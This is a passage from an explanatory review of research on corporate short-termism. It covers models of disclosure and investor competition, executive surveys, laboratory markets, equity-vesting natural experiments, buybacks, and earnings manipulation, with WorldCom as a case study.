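However, companies find it hard to stay vague. A manager who has invested and still had a good year will want to prove it, so investors will take silence to mean a bad year, and companies end up disclosing everything. Edmans and colleagues conclude that a legal limit on how much companies may disclose could help. They mention that Google declined to give earnings guidance when it went public, and Porsche was dropped from a German share index in 2001 for refusing to report quarterly. Both companies said they wanted to avoid short-termism. These examples are weak evidence, since a company may dislike scrutiny for other reasons.

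### Competing for informed investors

A company's owners can learn about their manager from its share price only if somebody has studied the company and traded on what they found. In *The short-termism trap*, Dow, Han and Sangiorgi (2024) assumed that such informed investors are scarce and may need their money back early. These investors therefore prefer companies where it will soon be clear whether projects have succeeded. Companies want to attract them because an informative share price makes it cheaper to motivate managers, particularly those who may leave before a long project ends.

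In the model, an informed investor's expected gain from studying a company is

(1 − λ)(1 − γτ)m,

where λ is the chance that the price already reveals what he has learned, γ is the chance that he has to sell early, τ is the chance that the company's project pays off late, and m is the average mispricing he can exploit. Investors move between companies until this gain is the same everywhere.

Suppose there are many companies, all with λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.8, and that γ = 0.5. An investor's expected gain is 0.30m at each of them. One company now chooses a quicker project, with τ = 0.4. The gain there rises to 0.40m, so informed investors move in until λ reaches 0.625 and the gain is back to 0.30m. The company gives up some profit from the longer project but gets a more informative price. If every other company then does the same, λ returns to 0.5 everywhere, because the number of informed investors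 hasn't changed. The companies have then all given up profit without getting more informative prices.

In this model, nobody hides anything, investors know how long each project will take, and the shareholders who choose the projects are themselves patient. The loss comes from competition between companies. Dow and colleagues found that it can reach 100 percent of the benefit of being listed on the stock market, but no more, because a company can always leave the market. The 100 percent figure is the worst case in the model, not an estimate for real companies.

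Longer vesting can reduce the problem but can't remove it, because investors' horizons would still be short. The model also predicts shorter projects when more companies are listed, and after a financial crisis that makes investors' capital scarcer. A few patient investors would make no difference, but with enough of them, companies would divide into a group with long projects and patient investors and a group with short projects and impatient ones. A good test would therefore use cases where investors' horizons change while executives' contracts stay the same.

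The model doesn't imply that shareholders with short horizons vote badly. Bebchuk and Levit modeled such voting separately and found that these shareholders would not prefer choices that leave long-term shareholders worse off.

### A spending cut as good news

Shares can also be too cheap. Suppose a share price falls because a large fund has to sell, and the manager knows that nothing is wrong with the company. Saying so won't convince investors, since the manager of a failing company would say it too. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) argues that the manager may cut research to prove that the company is sound.

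Cutting research to meet an earnings target can prove that a company is healthy, because the cut costs a failing company more. Suppose investors expect earnings of $50 million. A healthy company earns $48 million and can reach the target by dropping its least valuable $2 million of research. A company with lasting damage earns $40 million and would have to drop $10 million, including some of its best projects. If a cut that large is too expensive, only healthy companies reach the target, and investors can tell from the earnings report which companies are healthy. In Stein's model, by contrast, investors learn nothing when managers borrow from future earnings. A very strong company would beat the target without cutting.

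To test this, Aghamolla and colleagues used a 2003 scandal in which US regulators investigated several families of mutual funds for illegal trading. Customers withdrew their money, and the funds had to sell shares in companies that had nothing to do with the scandal. In data from 2000 to 2006, companies in which these funds held more shares were more likely to reach or narrowly beat their earnings target by cutting research. A one-standard-deviation increase in the funds' holdings raised the likelihood by 16.4 percentage points, compared with an average likelihood of 11.2 percent in the whole sample. The companies didn't cut research more often when they beat the target by more than three cents a share, which fits the prediction about very strong companies.

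Stein's theory would also predict more cuts under price pressure. The changes in share prices are more useful for telling the theories apart. Investors reacted more favourably to earnings when a company had reached its target by cutting research, but only among companies in which the funds held relatively many shares. These companies also had higher returns over the next three years than similar companies that were more likely to have lasting problems.

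The long-run returns are weaker evidence than the immediate reaction, because forced selling pushes a price below the company's value, and the price would tend to recover whether or not the manager cut research. The immediate reaction is harder to explain this way and suggests that investors did learn something from the cuts. But in the model, the lost research is still a real loss. Whether such a cut is short-termism depends on whether correcting the share price was worth more to the company than the research, and share returns alone can't show which was worth more.

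### Efficient prices and hidden actions

*The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Hellwig, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, seems to contradict Stein. It proves that when share prices equal fundamental value, companies invest efficiently and stick to the best long-term plan. In its model, the first shareholders decide how much to invest and then sell the company to new shareholders, who hire the workers and collect the profits. These separate decisions produce the plan that creates the most value when prices are efficient, but almost any departure from efficient prices leads to a different plan.

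An earlier model in *Imperfect Financial Markets and Investment Inefficiencies* (Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski, 2023) shows the reason for the inefficiency more simply. Some traders in the model have private information, and others trade for unrelated reasons. When demand is high, for whatever reason, the share price has to rise to the valuation of an unusually optimistic trader, and when demand is low it falls to that of an unusually pessimistic one. The price therefore overreacts in both directions. These errors cancel out for a company with equal chances of good and bad surprises, but they make the price too high on average for a company with a small chance of an enormous success and little to lose.

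Owners who plan to sell take this into account. Suppose a long-shot project costs $10 million and is worth $9 million, but the market will value it at $12 million on average. Owners who sell half their shares get $6 million from the market and keep a half worth $4.5 million, so they gain $0.5 million from a project that loses $1 million. Albagli and colleagues predict that companies will invest too much where the large risks are on the upside, and too little where they are mainly on the downside. Hellwig adds that owners sometimes close down good companies because investors have become too pessimistic about them. Across the economy, these attempts to raise share prices reduce total profits and depress share prices.

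Hellwig's result differs from Stein's because Hellwig assumes that investors can see how much the company invests. In Hellwig's model the price is P(z, k), where z is public news about the company's prospects and k is what the company actually invested. An owner who skips a good investment lowers k, so buyers pay less for the shares. In Stein's model the price depends on reported earnings, so it rises if the manager borrows more from future earnings than investors expect. Stein's prices still reflect all public information, but that information doesn't include how much the manager has borrowed.

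Hellwig also leaves out any conflict between managers and owners, but that difference matters less. Stein's manager invests efficiently once investors can see what he does. If Hellwig's buyers couldn't see k, the first shareholders would have no reason to invest, because they sell the whole company and the price wouldn't reflect their spending. Hellwig lists Stein's paper among those that blame psychological biases, although the investors and managers in Stein's model are rational.

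The two theories therefore predict different effects of disclosure. Requiring companies to publish all their investment would remove the distortion in Stein's model but not the one in Hellwig's. And if investors could see how much companies invested but still couldn't judge the quality, companies might stop underinvesting and instead overinvest in the way Bebchuk and Stole described.

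## Surveys of executives and laboratory markets

When a manager turns down a good project, the decision usually leaves no trace in the company's accounts or share price, so some researchers have asked managers directly. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed finance executives in 2003, most of them chief financial officers. They emailed the questionnaire to 3,174 members of an organisation of financial executives and left paper copies on the chairs at a New York conference. Executives at 401 companies replied, a response rate of 10.4 percent. Most of the results concern the 312 companies known to be publicly listed. The researchers also interviewed 20 executives for 40 to 90 minutes each and promised them anonymity.

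The companies were larger and more profitable than the average listed company. Late respondents gave much the same answers as early ones, which is weak evidence that those who never replied would have answered similarly.

### What executives said they would do

One question described a company that, near the end of a quarter, seemed likely to miss its earnings target. Executives rated the steps their own company might take within the accounting rules.

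| Step | Executives who agreed |
|---|---|
| Cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% |
| Record revenue this quarter, if the rules allow either this quarter or next | 40.4% |
| Offer customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39.1% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 27.9% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | 21.3% |
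| Change accounting assumptions, for example about pensions | 7.9% |

The 79.9 percent figure is weaker evidence of short-termism than it looks, because the survey question didn't specify that the spending was worth keeping. The 55.3 percent figure is better evidence, because these executives accepted a loss of value, though only a small one.

Another question described a project that would return 16 percent at a company whose investors require 12 percent, but starting it now would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90. If the project would reduce earnings from $2.00 to $1.90, which still meets that forecast, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent on average. If it would reduce them from $1.90 to $1.80, the average chance fell to 59 percent, and the proportion of executives who were certain to go ahead fell from 45 to 18 percent.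 The project was the same in both cases, so doubts about its quality can't easily explain the drop.

Executives were even less likely to accept the project when the company was going to miss the target anyway. The chance was 55 percent if earnings would otherwise be $1.80, and 52 percent if they would be $1.40. This surprised Graham and colleagues, because an executive who cared only about reaching the target would have nothing to lose by accepting the project at $1.40. Stein's model doesn't fit perfectly either. In his model, each cent of earnings has the same effect on the share price, so executives should have been equally willing to go ahead in all four cases. The executives may care about every cent and also about the target itself, or they may have assumed that a company doing so badly would be short of cash.

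Executives would also sacrifice value for steadier earnings. When asked to assume that cash flows stayed the same, 96.9 percent preferred smooth earnings to bumpy ones. Fifty-two percent said their company would make a small sacrifice in value to get smooth earnings, 24 percent a moderate one and 2 percent a large one. One executive described a company that unexpectedly gained $400 million from a sale and bought financial contracts that allowed it to report the gain as $40 million in each of the next ten quarters. The company apparently spent money on the contracts only to smooth its reported earnings.

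In an older survey, reported in 1995, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found that chief executives of Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the United States, used an average hurdle rate of 12.2 percent. Sampson and Shi (2018), in *Are US firms and markets becoming more short-term oriented?*, note that this was well above shareholders' average return, and that a 2017 study also found hurdle rates above the cost of capital. Stein's model predicts high hurdle rates. But a company might also set a high rate to correct for over-optimistic forecasts by the people proposing projects, in which case it would not be turning down good investments.

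### The reasons they gave

Most executives said they tried to meet earnings targets because of investors. Of those surveyed, 86.3 percent said meeting targets builds credibility with the capital market, and 82.2 percent said it maintains or raises the share price. The management team's reputation was a reason for 77.4 percent, but only 40.1 percent mentioned employee bonuses. Several interviewees explained that bonuses depended on internal targets, which were higher than analysts' forecasts. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that executives may also find it easier to admit to worrying about the share price than about their own pay.

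The interviews help explain why missing a target by one or two cents matters so much. Several finance chiefs assumed that every company manages its earnings. If so, investors will expect any healthy company to be able to find an extra cent, and will suspect that a company that misses has already used up its ways of raising earnings. One finance chief said that "if you see one cockroach, you immediately assume that there are hundreds" behind the walls. The managers in Stein's model would face the same suspicion if they stopped inflating earnings.

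The interviewed executives' motive differs somewhat from that of Stein's manager, though, who wants a high price for shares he is about to sell. The executives talked more about their careers. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." The nine reasons listed in the questionnaire didn't include executives selling their own shares, so the survey can't show how much such sales matter.

The survey also included 46 private companies, whose answers suggest that the stock market is not the only source of short-termism. Of these companies, 59.1 percent would delay a project even if this slightly reduced the company's value, and 86.4 percent would cut discretionary spending, about the same proportions as among listed companies. But avoiding a breach of loan conditions was a reason for 69.6 percent of the private companies and only 26.5 percent of the listed ones. Banks that judge a borrower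 by its earnings may therefore create much the same pressure as shareholders do, although 46 companies are too few for a precise comparison.

Technology companies were more willing than others to delay a project (71.8 percent against 52.8 percent), and unprofitable companies were more willing than profitable ones (70.7 percent against 50.7 percent). These answers also don't support the idea that managers are under less pressure when current earnings are a poor guide to the company's future, though the unprofitable companies may simply have had less cash to spare.

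### How far to trust the answers

Surveys are most useful for learning about motives, which accounts don't show but managers may admit to anonymously. They are much less useful for measuring the damage. The executives were describing what their companies might do in a hypothetical situation, and they rated the value sacrificed only as small, moderate or large, without being told how much "small" was. Their answers therefore can't establish the claim Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) made in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, that companies striving to hit earnings targets destroy more value than shareholders had lost in recent high-profile frauds. Records of what companies actually spent, for instance when executives' shares were about to vest, are better suited to measuring the damage.

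Graham and colleagues suggest that the survey may understate the problem, since executives have reason to hide decisions that reduce value. However, 15 of the 20 interviewees thought that every company would or should make such decisions to deliver earnings, as long as it followed accounting rules and the sacrifices weren't too large. This weakens the argument, because people who consider a practice normal have little reason to hide it.

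Most executives believed the market overreacts when a company misses its target, so they saw delaying a project as the lesser evil. They could be right. If a sudden fall in the share price would make it harder for a company to raise money, avoiding the fall may be worth more than starting a project on time. But an executive who delayed the project to protect his own job would probably give the same explanation. The survey can't distinguish between these motives, because it contains only the executives' account of how investors react.

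The low figures for accounting methods may partly reflect the survey's timing. It followed accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 had made executives certify their companies' accounts. One finance chief pointed out that auditors can question a company's accounting but can't easily challenge an ordinary business decision. In a later survey with Ilia Dichev, the same researchers asked finance chiefs about other companies. The finance chiefs estimated, on average, that about 20 percent of companies misrepresent their performance in any given period, typically by about 10 percent of earnings per share. They had less reason to hide other companies' behaviour than their own, but they also knew less about it.

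### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, researchers can observe everything the manager does and know exactly what a share is worth. Bao, Halim and colleagues (2021) used small experimental markets to study how share ownership affects managers (*Managerial incentives and stock price dynamics*). According to their working paper, *CEO Incentives and Stock Price Dynamics*, the subjects were 236 university students. In each market, one student managed a company with 200 shares, and four or five others traded the shares over ten periods of 100 seconds.

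A share was worth 110 units of the experiment's currency at the start. In each period the manager chose an effort level from 0 to 4, which cost her 50 times the level squared. Each level above 2 added 5 units to the value of a share, and each level below 2 subtracted 5. The traders learned her choice at the end of the period. After the tenth period, shareholders received the final value of their shares. At the end of the session, the researchers paid each student according to her wealth in one randomly chosen round.

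Every manager received a fixed salary. Some also received a cash bonus equal to 20 percent of the value they created. The others instead received 40 of the 200 shares, which gave them the same reward for the same effort. In some markets with each type of pay, managers could also trade shares.

A manager who couldn't trade earned the most by choosing effort 2. Raising her effort to 4 would have added 2,000 units to the company's value each period, but she would have received only 400 of the gain, and the extra effort would have cost her 600. With between 10 and 30 extra shares, she would have earned the most by choosing effort 3, and with more than 30, by choosing effort 4.

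| Manager's pay | Average effort | Average gap between price and value |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus, no trading | 2.22 | 9.1% |
| Shares, no trading | 2.16 | 4.5% |
| Cash bonus, trading allowed | 2.53 | 11.8% |
| Shares, trading allowed | 2.39 | 11.3% |

Managers did not work harder for shares than for an equivalent cash bonus. They worked harder when they could trade, because they bought about 18 extra shares on average and so had more to gain from their own effort. The evidence for this increase in effort was stronger in the cash-bonus markets than in the share markets. These results support Jensen and Murphy's argument that managers need a large stake in the company, and suggest that its size matters more than whether it takes the form of shares. But Bao and colleagues cite an experiment by Füllbrunn and Haruvy in which management teams with more shares voted less in shareholders' interests.

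The experiment doesn't test whether share-based pay makes managers short-sighted, because the managers had no way to raise current earnings at the expense of later ones, and the traders soon found out how hard the managers had worked. Even in Stein's model, managers invest efficiently when investors can see what they do. The short-termism in that model also comes from managers who sell shares, whereas about 90 percent of the managers who could trade in the experiment ended up with more shares than they started with. The traders' good information may also explain why bubbles were rare in the experiment, while the surveyed executives complained that real investors overreact.

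In *Capital market pressure, disclosure frequency-induced earnings/cash flow conflict, and managerial myopia*, Bhojraj and Libby (2005) studied how experienced financial managers chose between higher earnings soon and more cash in total. Graham and colleagues cited the experiment as consistent with their survey. The journal retracted the paper in 2015, so it can no longer be used as evidence.

*Financial Reporting Regulation in the Laboratory* (Dai, Bao and Zhu, 2025) examined earnings management by testing the effects of a possible audit and of limits on how far reported earnings could be manipulated. A possible audit and a tight limit both made earnings reports more informative and share prices more accurate. With a weak limit, reports were less informative and prices less accurate than with no limit at all.

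The gains from tighter rules suggest that investors in the experiment, unlike those in Stein's model, could not fully correct for manipulation. But some of the improvement came because the rules also led subjects to pay for costly signals of their company's quality. Under limits, they spent too much on these signals, which is why Dai and colleagues found that audits improved overall welfare more.

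The surveyed finance chiefs described a similar substitution. Because auditors and regulators were watching their accounting more closely, they preferred to reach their targets through business decisions, such as delaying a project. Rules against manipulating the accounts seem to have encouraged the students to buy signals and the executives to cut spending, both of which are costly ways of impressing investors.

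## Natural experiments: investment when executives' shares are about to vest

An executive who says in a survey that she would delay a good project may not do so in practice. Researchers have therefore compared how much companies spend when their executives are about to sell shares with how much they spend at other times.

Comparing companies with short-term pay to companies with long-term pay would not show whether short-term pay reduces investment, because boards choose how to pay their executives. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, point to Gopalan and colleagues' finding that pay takes longer to vest at companies that do more research. A company with few long-term projects may invest little and let its executives sell early, even if the pay has no effect on investment. Comparing companies by how many shares their executives sell has a similar problem,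 because an executive who learns that a new product is failing may respond by both selling her shares and cutting spending on the product.

### Vesting dates as an experiment

Edmans and colleagues instead used the value of the shares and options due to vest in each quarter. Boards usually fix the vesting schedule when they make the grant, and most grants take three to five years to vest fully. Suppose a grant made in February 2005 vests in four yearly parts. One part vests in the first quarter of 2008, and none vests in the second. The board could hardly have known in 2005 which projects would be available in early 2008. If many companies invest less in quarters when shares or options vest, the vesting is a likely cause.

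The method works only if executives sell when their shares vest, and they have several reasons to. Much of their wealth depends on one company, and vesting shares bring a tax bill. Many boards also require executives to hold a minimum number of vested shares, so when new shares vest, executives can sell others they had to keep. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between quarters, chief executives sold $140,000 more in shares, or 16 percent of the average amount sold.

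Fixing the vesting dates early doesn't remove every difficulty. Some shares vest only if the company reaches a profit target, so a spending cut could cause the vesting. A board might foresee a quiet period and schedule vesting for it. Grants also tend to vest in the same season every year, because they vest on anniversaries, and a company's spending may vary with the seasons for other reasons.

### The fall in investment

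The sample had 26,724 observations, each covering one chief executive in one quarter, with pay data for 2006 to 2010. Edmans and colleagues compared each company with itself over time and controlled for its share performance, cash, debt, and the rest of the executive's pay. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, annualized growth in research and net capital spending was lower by 0.2 percent of the company's assets. That is 11 percent of the average ratio of investment to assets, or about $1.8 million a year for the median company.

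Four other measures of investment growth also fell. The results for the level of investment were weaker. All five estimates were negative, but only one was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. One possible reason is that executives find it easier to hire fewer researchers than to dismiss existing ones.

The result held when Edmans and colleagues counted only shares whose vesting depends on time alone, so profit targets can't explain it. It also held for grants at least two years old, which makes it unlikely that boards had foreseen the slow quarters. Seasonal spending is harder to rule out, because the comparison removed seasonal patterns that companies share but not a habit peculiar to one company, such as always spending little in the quarter when its grants happen to vest.

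A company reports a quarter's earnings only after the quarter has ended, so an executive who sells during the quarter gains from a spending cut only if investors hear about the higher profit early. In quarters with more vesting equity, analysts raised their earnings forecasts and companies issued positive guidance more often, but not negative guidance. Around the time companies issued positive guidance, their share prices rose by an average of 2.5 percent relative to the market. Chief executives sold an average of $958,000 of shares in the 20 trading days after the guidance, so the rise was worth about $24,000 to them. That is small compared with their unvested equity, which averaged $5.7 million in the sample. But in Stein's model, too, a manager may cost the company far more than he gains.

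Executives cut research and capital spending even though both appear clearly in the accounts. Bebchuk and Stole's theory predicts that short-term pressure makes managers spend too much on investment that investors can see. Timing may explain the difference, because here investors hear the guidance first and see the spending figures later, perhaps after the executive has sold shares.

When vesting was one standard deviation higher, companies were also 4 percentage points more likely to beat their earnings target by a cent or less, compared with an average of 11.1 percent. Their chance of beating it by more than a cent did not rise. This fits the surveyed executives' concern with the last cent, and suggests that executives told investors about most of the extra profit in advance but left themselves a small margin for beating the target.

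### Waste or good projects

Jensen's followers could say that these companies, like the bought-out companies Kaplan studied, were only cutting waste. Edmans and colleagues could not observe whether the investment was worth making, so they looked for indirect signs.

An executive who was becoming generally more efficient would probably reduce other costs too. But production costs and operating expenses did not fall relative to sales, and sales did not grow faster. This is only weak evidence against Jensen's view, since an executive could stop a bad project without changing anything else.

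The cuts were larger at companies with few big shareholders. Edmans and colleagues take this as a sign of short-termism, because big shareholders have more reason to study a company's long-run value and would be harder to impress with one quarter's profit. But less closely watched companies may also have more waste to cut. The cuts were also concentrated in larger and older companies, the kind Jensen accused of overspending.

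Investment partly recovered over the following three quarters, although the estimates were not significant for every measure. This recovery is the best evidence in the study that some of the cuts were short-termist, because an executive who had postponed a good project would have reason to restart it, while one who had cancelled a wasteful project would have little. It isn't conclusive, because a company that regularly spends little in its vesting quarter would show the same fall and recovery.

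If executives mostly postponed projects, the damage was also smaller than the fall in investment suggests. Suppose a project would add $4 million to a company's value and shareholders require a return of 10 percent a year. Delaying it by three months costs them only about $94,000, unless a competitor uses the time to get ahead.

### An accounting change that brought vesting forward

A single event that changed many vesting dates at once would avoid the seasonal problem. Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, found one in FAS 123-R, an American accounting rule adopted in December 2004. It required companies to deduct the cost of stock options from their earnings, including unvested options granted years earlier. A company could avoid the charge on these old options by letting them vest before the rule took effect, and 723 companies did. Their chief executives'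 incentives from unvested equity fell by 78 percent.

The companies that chose to do this may have differed from others, but their deadlines were close to random. The rule applied from the first financial year starting after 15 June 2005, and most companies had chosen their financial years long before anyone proposed it. A company whose year ended in June had to comply from July 2005, and one whose year ended in December from January 2006, so both had to bring vesting forward during 2005. A company whose year ended in May could wait until May 2006. Ladika and Sautner could therefore check whether companies with early deadlines cut investment in 2005 and those with late deadlines cut it in 2006.

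Ladika and Sautner found cuts in both research and capital spending. Total investment fell by $14 million at the median company that brought vesting forward, and it fell more where the executive's incentives had shortened more. Soon afterwards, these companies reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65 percent more options and sold most of the resulting shares. In the 2014 draft of the study, the early-deadline companies showed no such difference in investment in the years before the rule, so a long-standing difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain the result.

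However, the rule may also have affected investment by lowering reported earnings. Cronqvist, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *Limited Attention to Detail in Financial Markets*, found that deducting the cost of options reduced companies' reported earnings growth, and that analysts and investors then valued the companies less, even though their underlying profitability had not changed. Bringing vesting forward spared a company the charge on old options but not on new ones. Some executives may therefore have cut spending to make up for lower reported earnings, whether or not their own options vested early. But executives whose incentives had shortened more made larger cuts, which suggests that vesting mattered as well.

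Executives who could take their options with them were also freer to leave. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) reports that the rate at which chief executives left voluntarily rose from 5 to 21 percent after the same change. A chief executive who expects to leave has less reason to start a long project, even if he isn't trying to raise the share price. A resulting drop in investment would be an effect of shorter vesting, but not the one in Stein's model.

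Despite these complications, the two studies together make a good case that earlier vesting reduces investment, because they use different methods and mostly have different weaknesses. It is less clear whether the lost investment was worth having. The 2014 draft reports that shares of companies that brought vesting forward did about 14 percent worse than the market over the next two years, after an adjustment for risk. But these companies chose to change their vesting dates, so comparing them with the whole market loses the benefit of the near-random deadlines. Companies with worse prospects may have been keener to avoid the accounting charge. The draft also notes that its method measures the effect only at companies open to bringing vesting forward, so other companies might respond differently.

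### Buybacks and acquisitions

Researchers can't easily tell from later share returns whether a spending cut was a mistake, because the cut has no clear announcement date and many other decisions affect returns. In *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022) therefore studied share buybacks and acquisitions, which can also raise a share price quickly.

Returns are a better test of a buyback because a buyback is itself an investment in the company's shares. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, each really worth $90, and buys back 10 million of them at $100. Spending $1 billion reduces the company's value from $9 billion to $8 billion, or $88.89 for each of the remaining 90 million shares. The remaining shareholders lose $100 million to the sellers, even if the buyback did not contribute to the later fall in price.

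Acquisitions have an announcement date and are often large enough to affect returns for years. Edmans and colleagues give the example of Bazaarvoice, which bought a competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Bazaarvoice's share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued to undo the deal, and the price later fell below $7. Executives had written internally that the purchase would eliminate their main competitor, so they may have suspected that the authorities would object.

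The study used monthly data from 2006 to 2015. The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity. Returns are measured relative to the market.

| | Buybacks | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance in a month | 24.5% | 5.7% |
| Change in that chance | +1.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Return in the first year afterwards | −0.44% | −0.25% |
| Return in the second year afterwards | −0.44% | −0.24% |

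Returns after buybacks were also 0.19 percent lower in the third year. These differences are small and depend on how the researchers measured vesting and returns. In a 2019 draft that used quarterly data, the figures for the first two years after a buyback were 1.11 and 0.75 percent.

Edmans and colleagues also found that chief executives sold many of their own shares shortly after announcing a buyback. An executive who thinks the shares are cheap enough for the company to buy has little reason to rush to sell her own. These executives may have used the company's money to raise the share price so that they could sell at a higher price.

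### The calendar and the share price

Dittmann, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Equity-based compensation and the timing of share repurchases*, offer a less suspicious explanation for why buybacks coincide with vesting. Many companies bar themselves and their executives from trading the company's shares in the weeks before an earnings announcement, when insiders know more than investors do. Buybacks increase once this blackout ends, and their volume is 42 percent higher in the second month of a company's financial quarter than in the first. Boards also tend to grant equity in the ten days after an earnings announcement. Since grants vest on anniversaries, vesting dates also tend to fall around later announcements. Buybacks and vesting would therefore coincide even if no executive had planned it.

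Dittmann and colleagues tested this on 251,642 company-months from 2006 to 2019. The link between vesting and buybacks disappeared once they controlled for the month of the financial year and the proportion of each month under blackout. More than 86 percent of the monthly variation in vesting remained after these adjustments, so they could still have found a link. Companies also did not buy back more shares in years when more equity vested. Blackouts similarly explained the timing of executives' own sales. When no blackout came before a buyback announcement, chief executives sold no more after it than before.

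The lower returns raise a different problem because the share price affects both vesting equity and later returns. Vesting equity is measured as the number of vesting shares multiplied by their price. If 10,000 shares vest every February and the price falls from $150 one year to $100 the next, vesting equity falls from $1.5 million to $1 million, although the executive can sell just as many shares. If unusually high prices tend to fall back, low returns will follow high vesting equity whatever the executive does.

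Dittmann and colleagues reproduced the lower returns and found that the pattern was stronger in months without a buyback. The pattern disappeared when they recorded only whether any equity had vested, and reversed when they used the number of vesting shares. Returns after buybacks in vesting months were positive on average and about as high as returns after buybacks in general. This is strong evidence that harmful buybacks do not cause the lower returns.

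The same problem is unlikely to have caused the fall in investment that Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found. Companies with high share prices usually have good opportunities and invest more, which would have hidden the effect of vesting.

Dittmann and colleagues did not test acquisitions, but the finding on returns after acquisitions uses the same measure of vesting equity, so the share price may distort it too. Edmans, Fang and Huang tried to reduce such problems by also comparing each company with others of similar size, valuation and past returns. In that comparison, the lower returns lasted four years.

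They also found that acquisitions made when more equity was vesting led to more write-downs of *goodwill*, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. A write-down means the buyer has acknowledged that the acquired company is worth less than it had recorded. It doesn't depend directly on the buyer's later share returns, so it is better evidence of a bad decision than those returns. But a company may also overpay because share prices are high across the market, which also makes vesting equity worth more. Repeating the acquisition tests with the number of vesting shares instead of their value would help separate the two explanations.

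## Archives and cases: managed earnings and managed expectations

An executive who wants this quarter's earnings to look better can cut spending, but she can also change how the company counts its profit or lower the figure that investors will compare it with. The last two practices leave traces in company filings, and the worst cases end in court.

### How accounting moves profit between years

Suppose a company sells $100 million of goods on credit, and the goods cost it $85 million. Past experience suggests that customers will fail to pay 8 percent of what they owe. An honest accountant deducts that $8 million and reports a profit of $7 million. If the manager instead assumes that only 3 percent will go unpaid, the company reports $12 million. The next year customers pay $92 million, $5 million less than the accounts assumed, and the company has to deduct the difference from that year's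 profit. The manager's assumption moves $5 million of profit from the second year to the first, but the cash collected and the total profit over the two years stay the same.

The trick is hard to repeat. If sales stay the same, the company starts the second year $5 million behind. To overstate earnings by $5 million again, the manager has to overstate the new customers' payments by $10 million. But even if he assumes that every customer will pay, he overstates them by only $8 million.

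Recording an expense as an asset can have a much bigger effect. Suppose a telephone company pays other networks $100 million to carry this year's calls. The calls are over, so it should deduct the whole amount from this year's profit. If it records the payment as an asset with a ten-year life, it deducts only $10 million, and this year's profit rises by $90 million. Profit in each of the next nine years is $10 million lower. If the company does the same every year, the gain shrinks to $80 million in the second year and to nothing by the tenth, because it must also deduct $10 million a year for each earlier payment.

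In Stein's model, managers give up good projects, but a company can use either of these methods without doing so. The harm comes when investors, lenders or the managers themselves act on the wrong figures.

### WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, was worth more than $180 billion at its peak in 1999. The Securities and Exchange Commission later sued WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers. According to the complaint, Ebbers and other executives knew by about September 2000 that results were falling well short of what they had told investors to expect.

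WorldCom's managers first used *reserves*, which are amounts a company has already deducted from profit to cover bills it expects. In October 2000 and February 2001, the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had his staff draw on reserves to reduce the company's "line costs", the fees it paid to use other networks. The staff had no business reason for these entries, which came to hundreds of millions of dollars. By March 2001 Sullivan had decided that the reserves couldn't support further reductions, and his staff began recording line costs as assets. In its first complaint, from June 2002, the SEC alleged that senior managers moved enough of these costs each time to keep earnings in line with analysts' forecasts.

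| | Reported by WorldCom | Actual, according to the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Line costs, 2001 | $14.739 billion | $17.794 billion |
| Result before tax, 2001 | $2.393 billion profit | $662 million loss |
| Line costs, first quarter of 2002 | $3.479 billion | $4.276 billion |
| Result before tax, first quarter of 2002 | $240 million profit | $557 million loss |

These entries added about $3.85 billion to profit. According to the complaint against Ebbers, which also covers the other adjustments, the total was $9 billion or more. The complaint also alleges that Sullivan warned Ebbers more than once that meeting expectations would take accounting with no legitimate justification, and that Ebbers answered, in substance, "We have to hit our numbers." These are allegations, but a jury convicted Ebbers of fraud in 2005. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy within a month of revealing the fraud. Its shareholders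 lost everything, and its bonds lost about two-thirds of their value.

Ebbers himself had set some of the targets behind these expectations, knowing that the company couldn't reach them honestly. His motive differed from that of Stein's manager, who is about to sell shares. Prosecutors argued at Ebbers's trial that he had borrowed about $400 million against his WorldCom shares and couldn't afford a fall in the price.

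Investors in Stein's model allow for inflated earnings, but WorldCom's investors had not, since the share price dropped further when they found out. The model therefore describes routine earnings management better than it describes a large fraud.

### Persuasion, misleading emphasis and fraud

Few companies do what WorldCom did. *CEO incentives and earnings management* (Bergstresser and Philippon, 2006) cites Yablon and Hill's observation that most ways of manipulating earnings are either legal or effectively beyond the reach of the law. A manager who has to estimate what share of the debts owed to the company will go unpaid can defend a range of figures, and it is hard to prove that he chose 7 percent over 8 to raise profit.

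The fraud rule that the SEC applied to WorldCom forbids making untrue statements about important facts or leaving out important facts when that makes other statements misleading. The SEC complained, for instance, that WorldCom had not told investors that it had changed how it treated line costs. A person has to act knowingly or recklessly to break the rule.

A chief executive who describes a good year enthusiastically and with accurate figures is persuading investors lawfully. If she spends most of her speech on the one division that is growing, investors may come away with too high an opinion of the company even if every sentence is true. Such emphasis becomes fraud if it conceals an important fact that investors needed in order to understand what she told them. Much misleading emphasis never reaches a court because it is often a matter of judgement whether it conceals such a fact.

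### Does share-based pay encourage manipulation?

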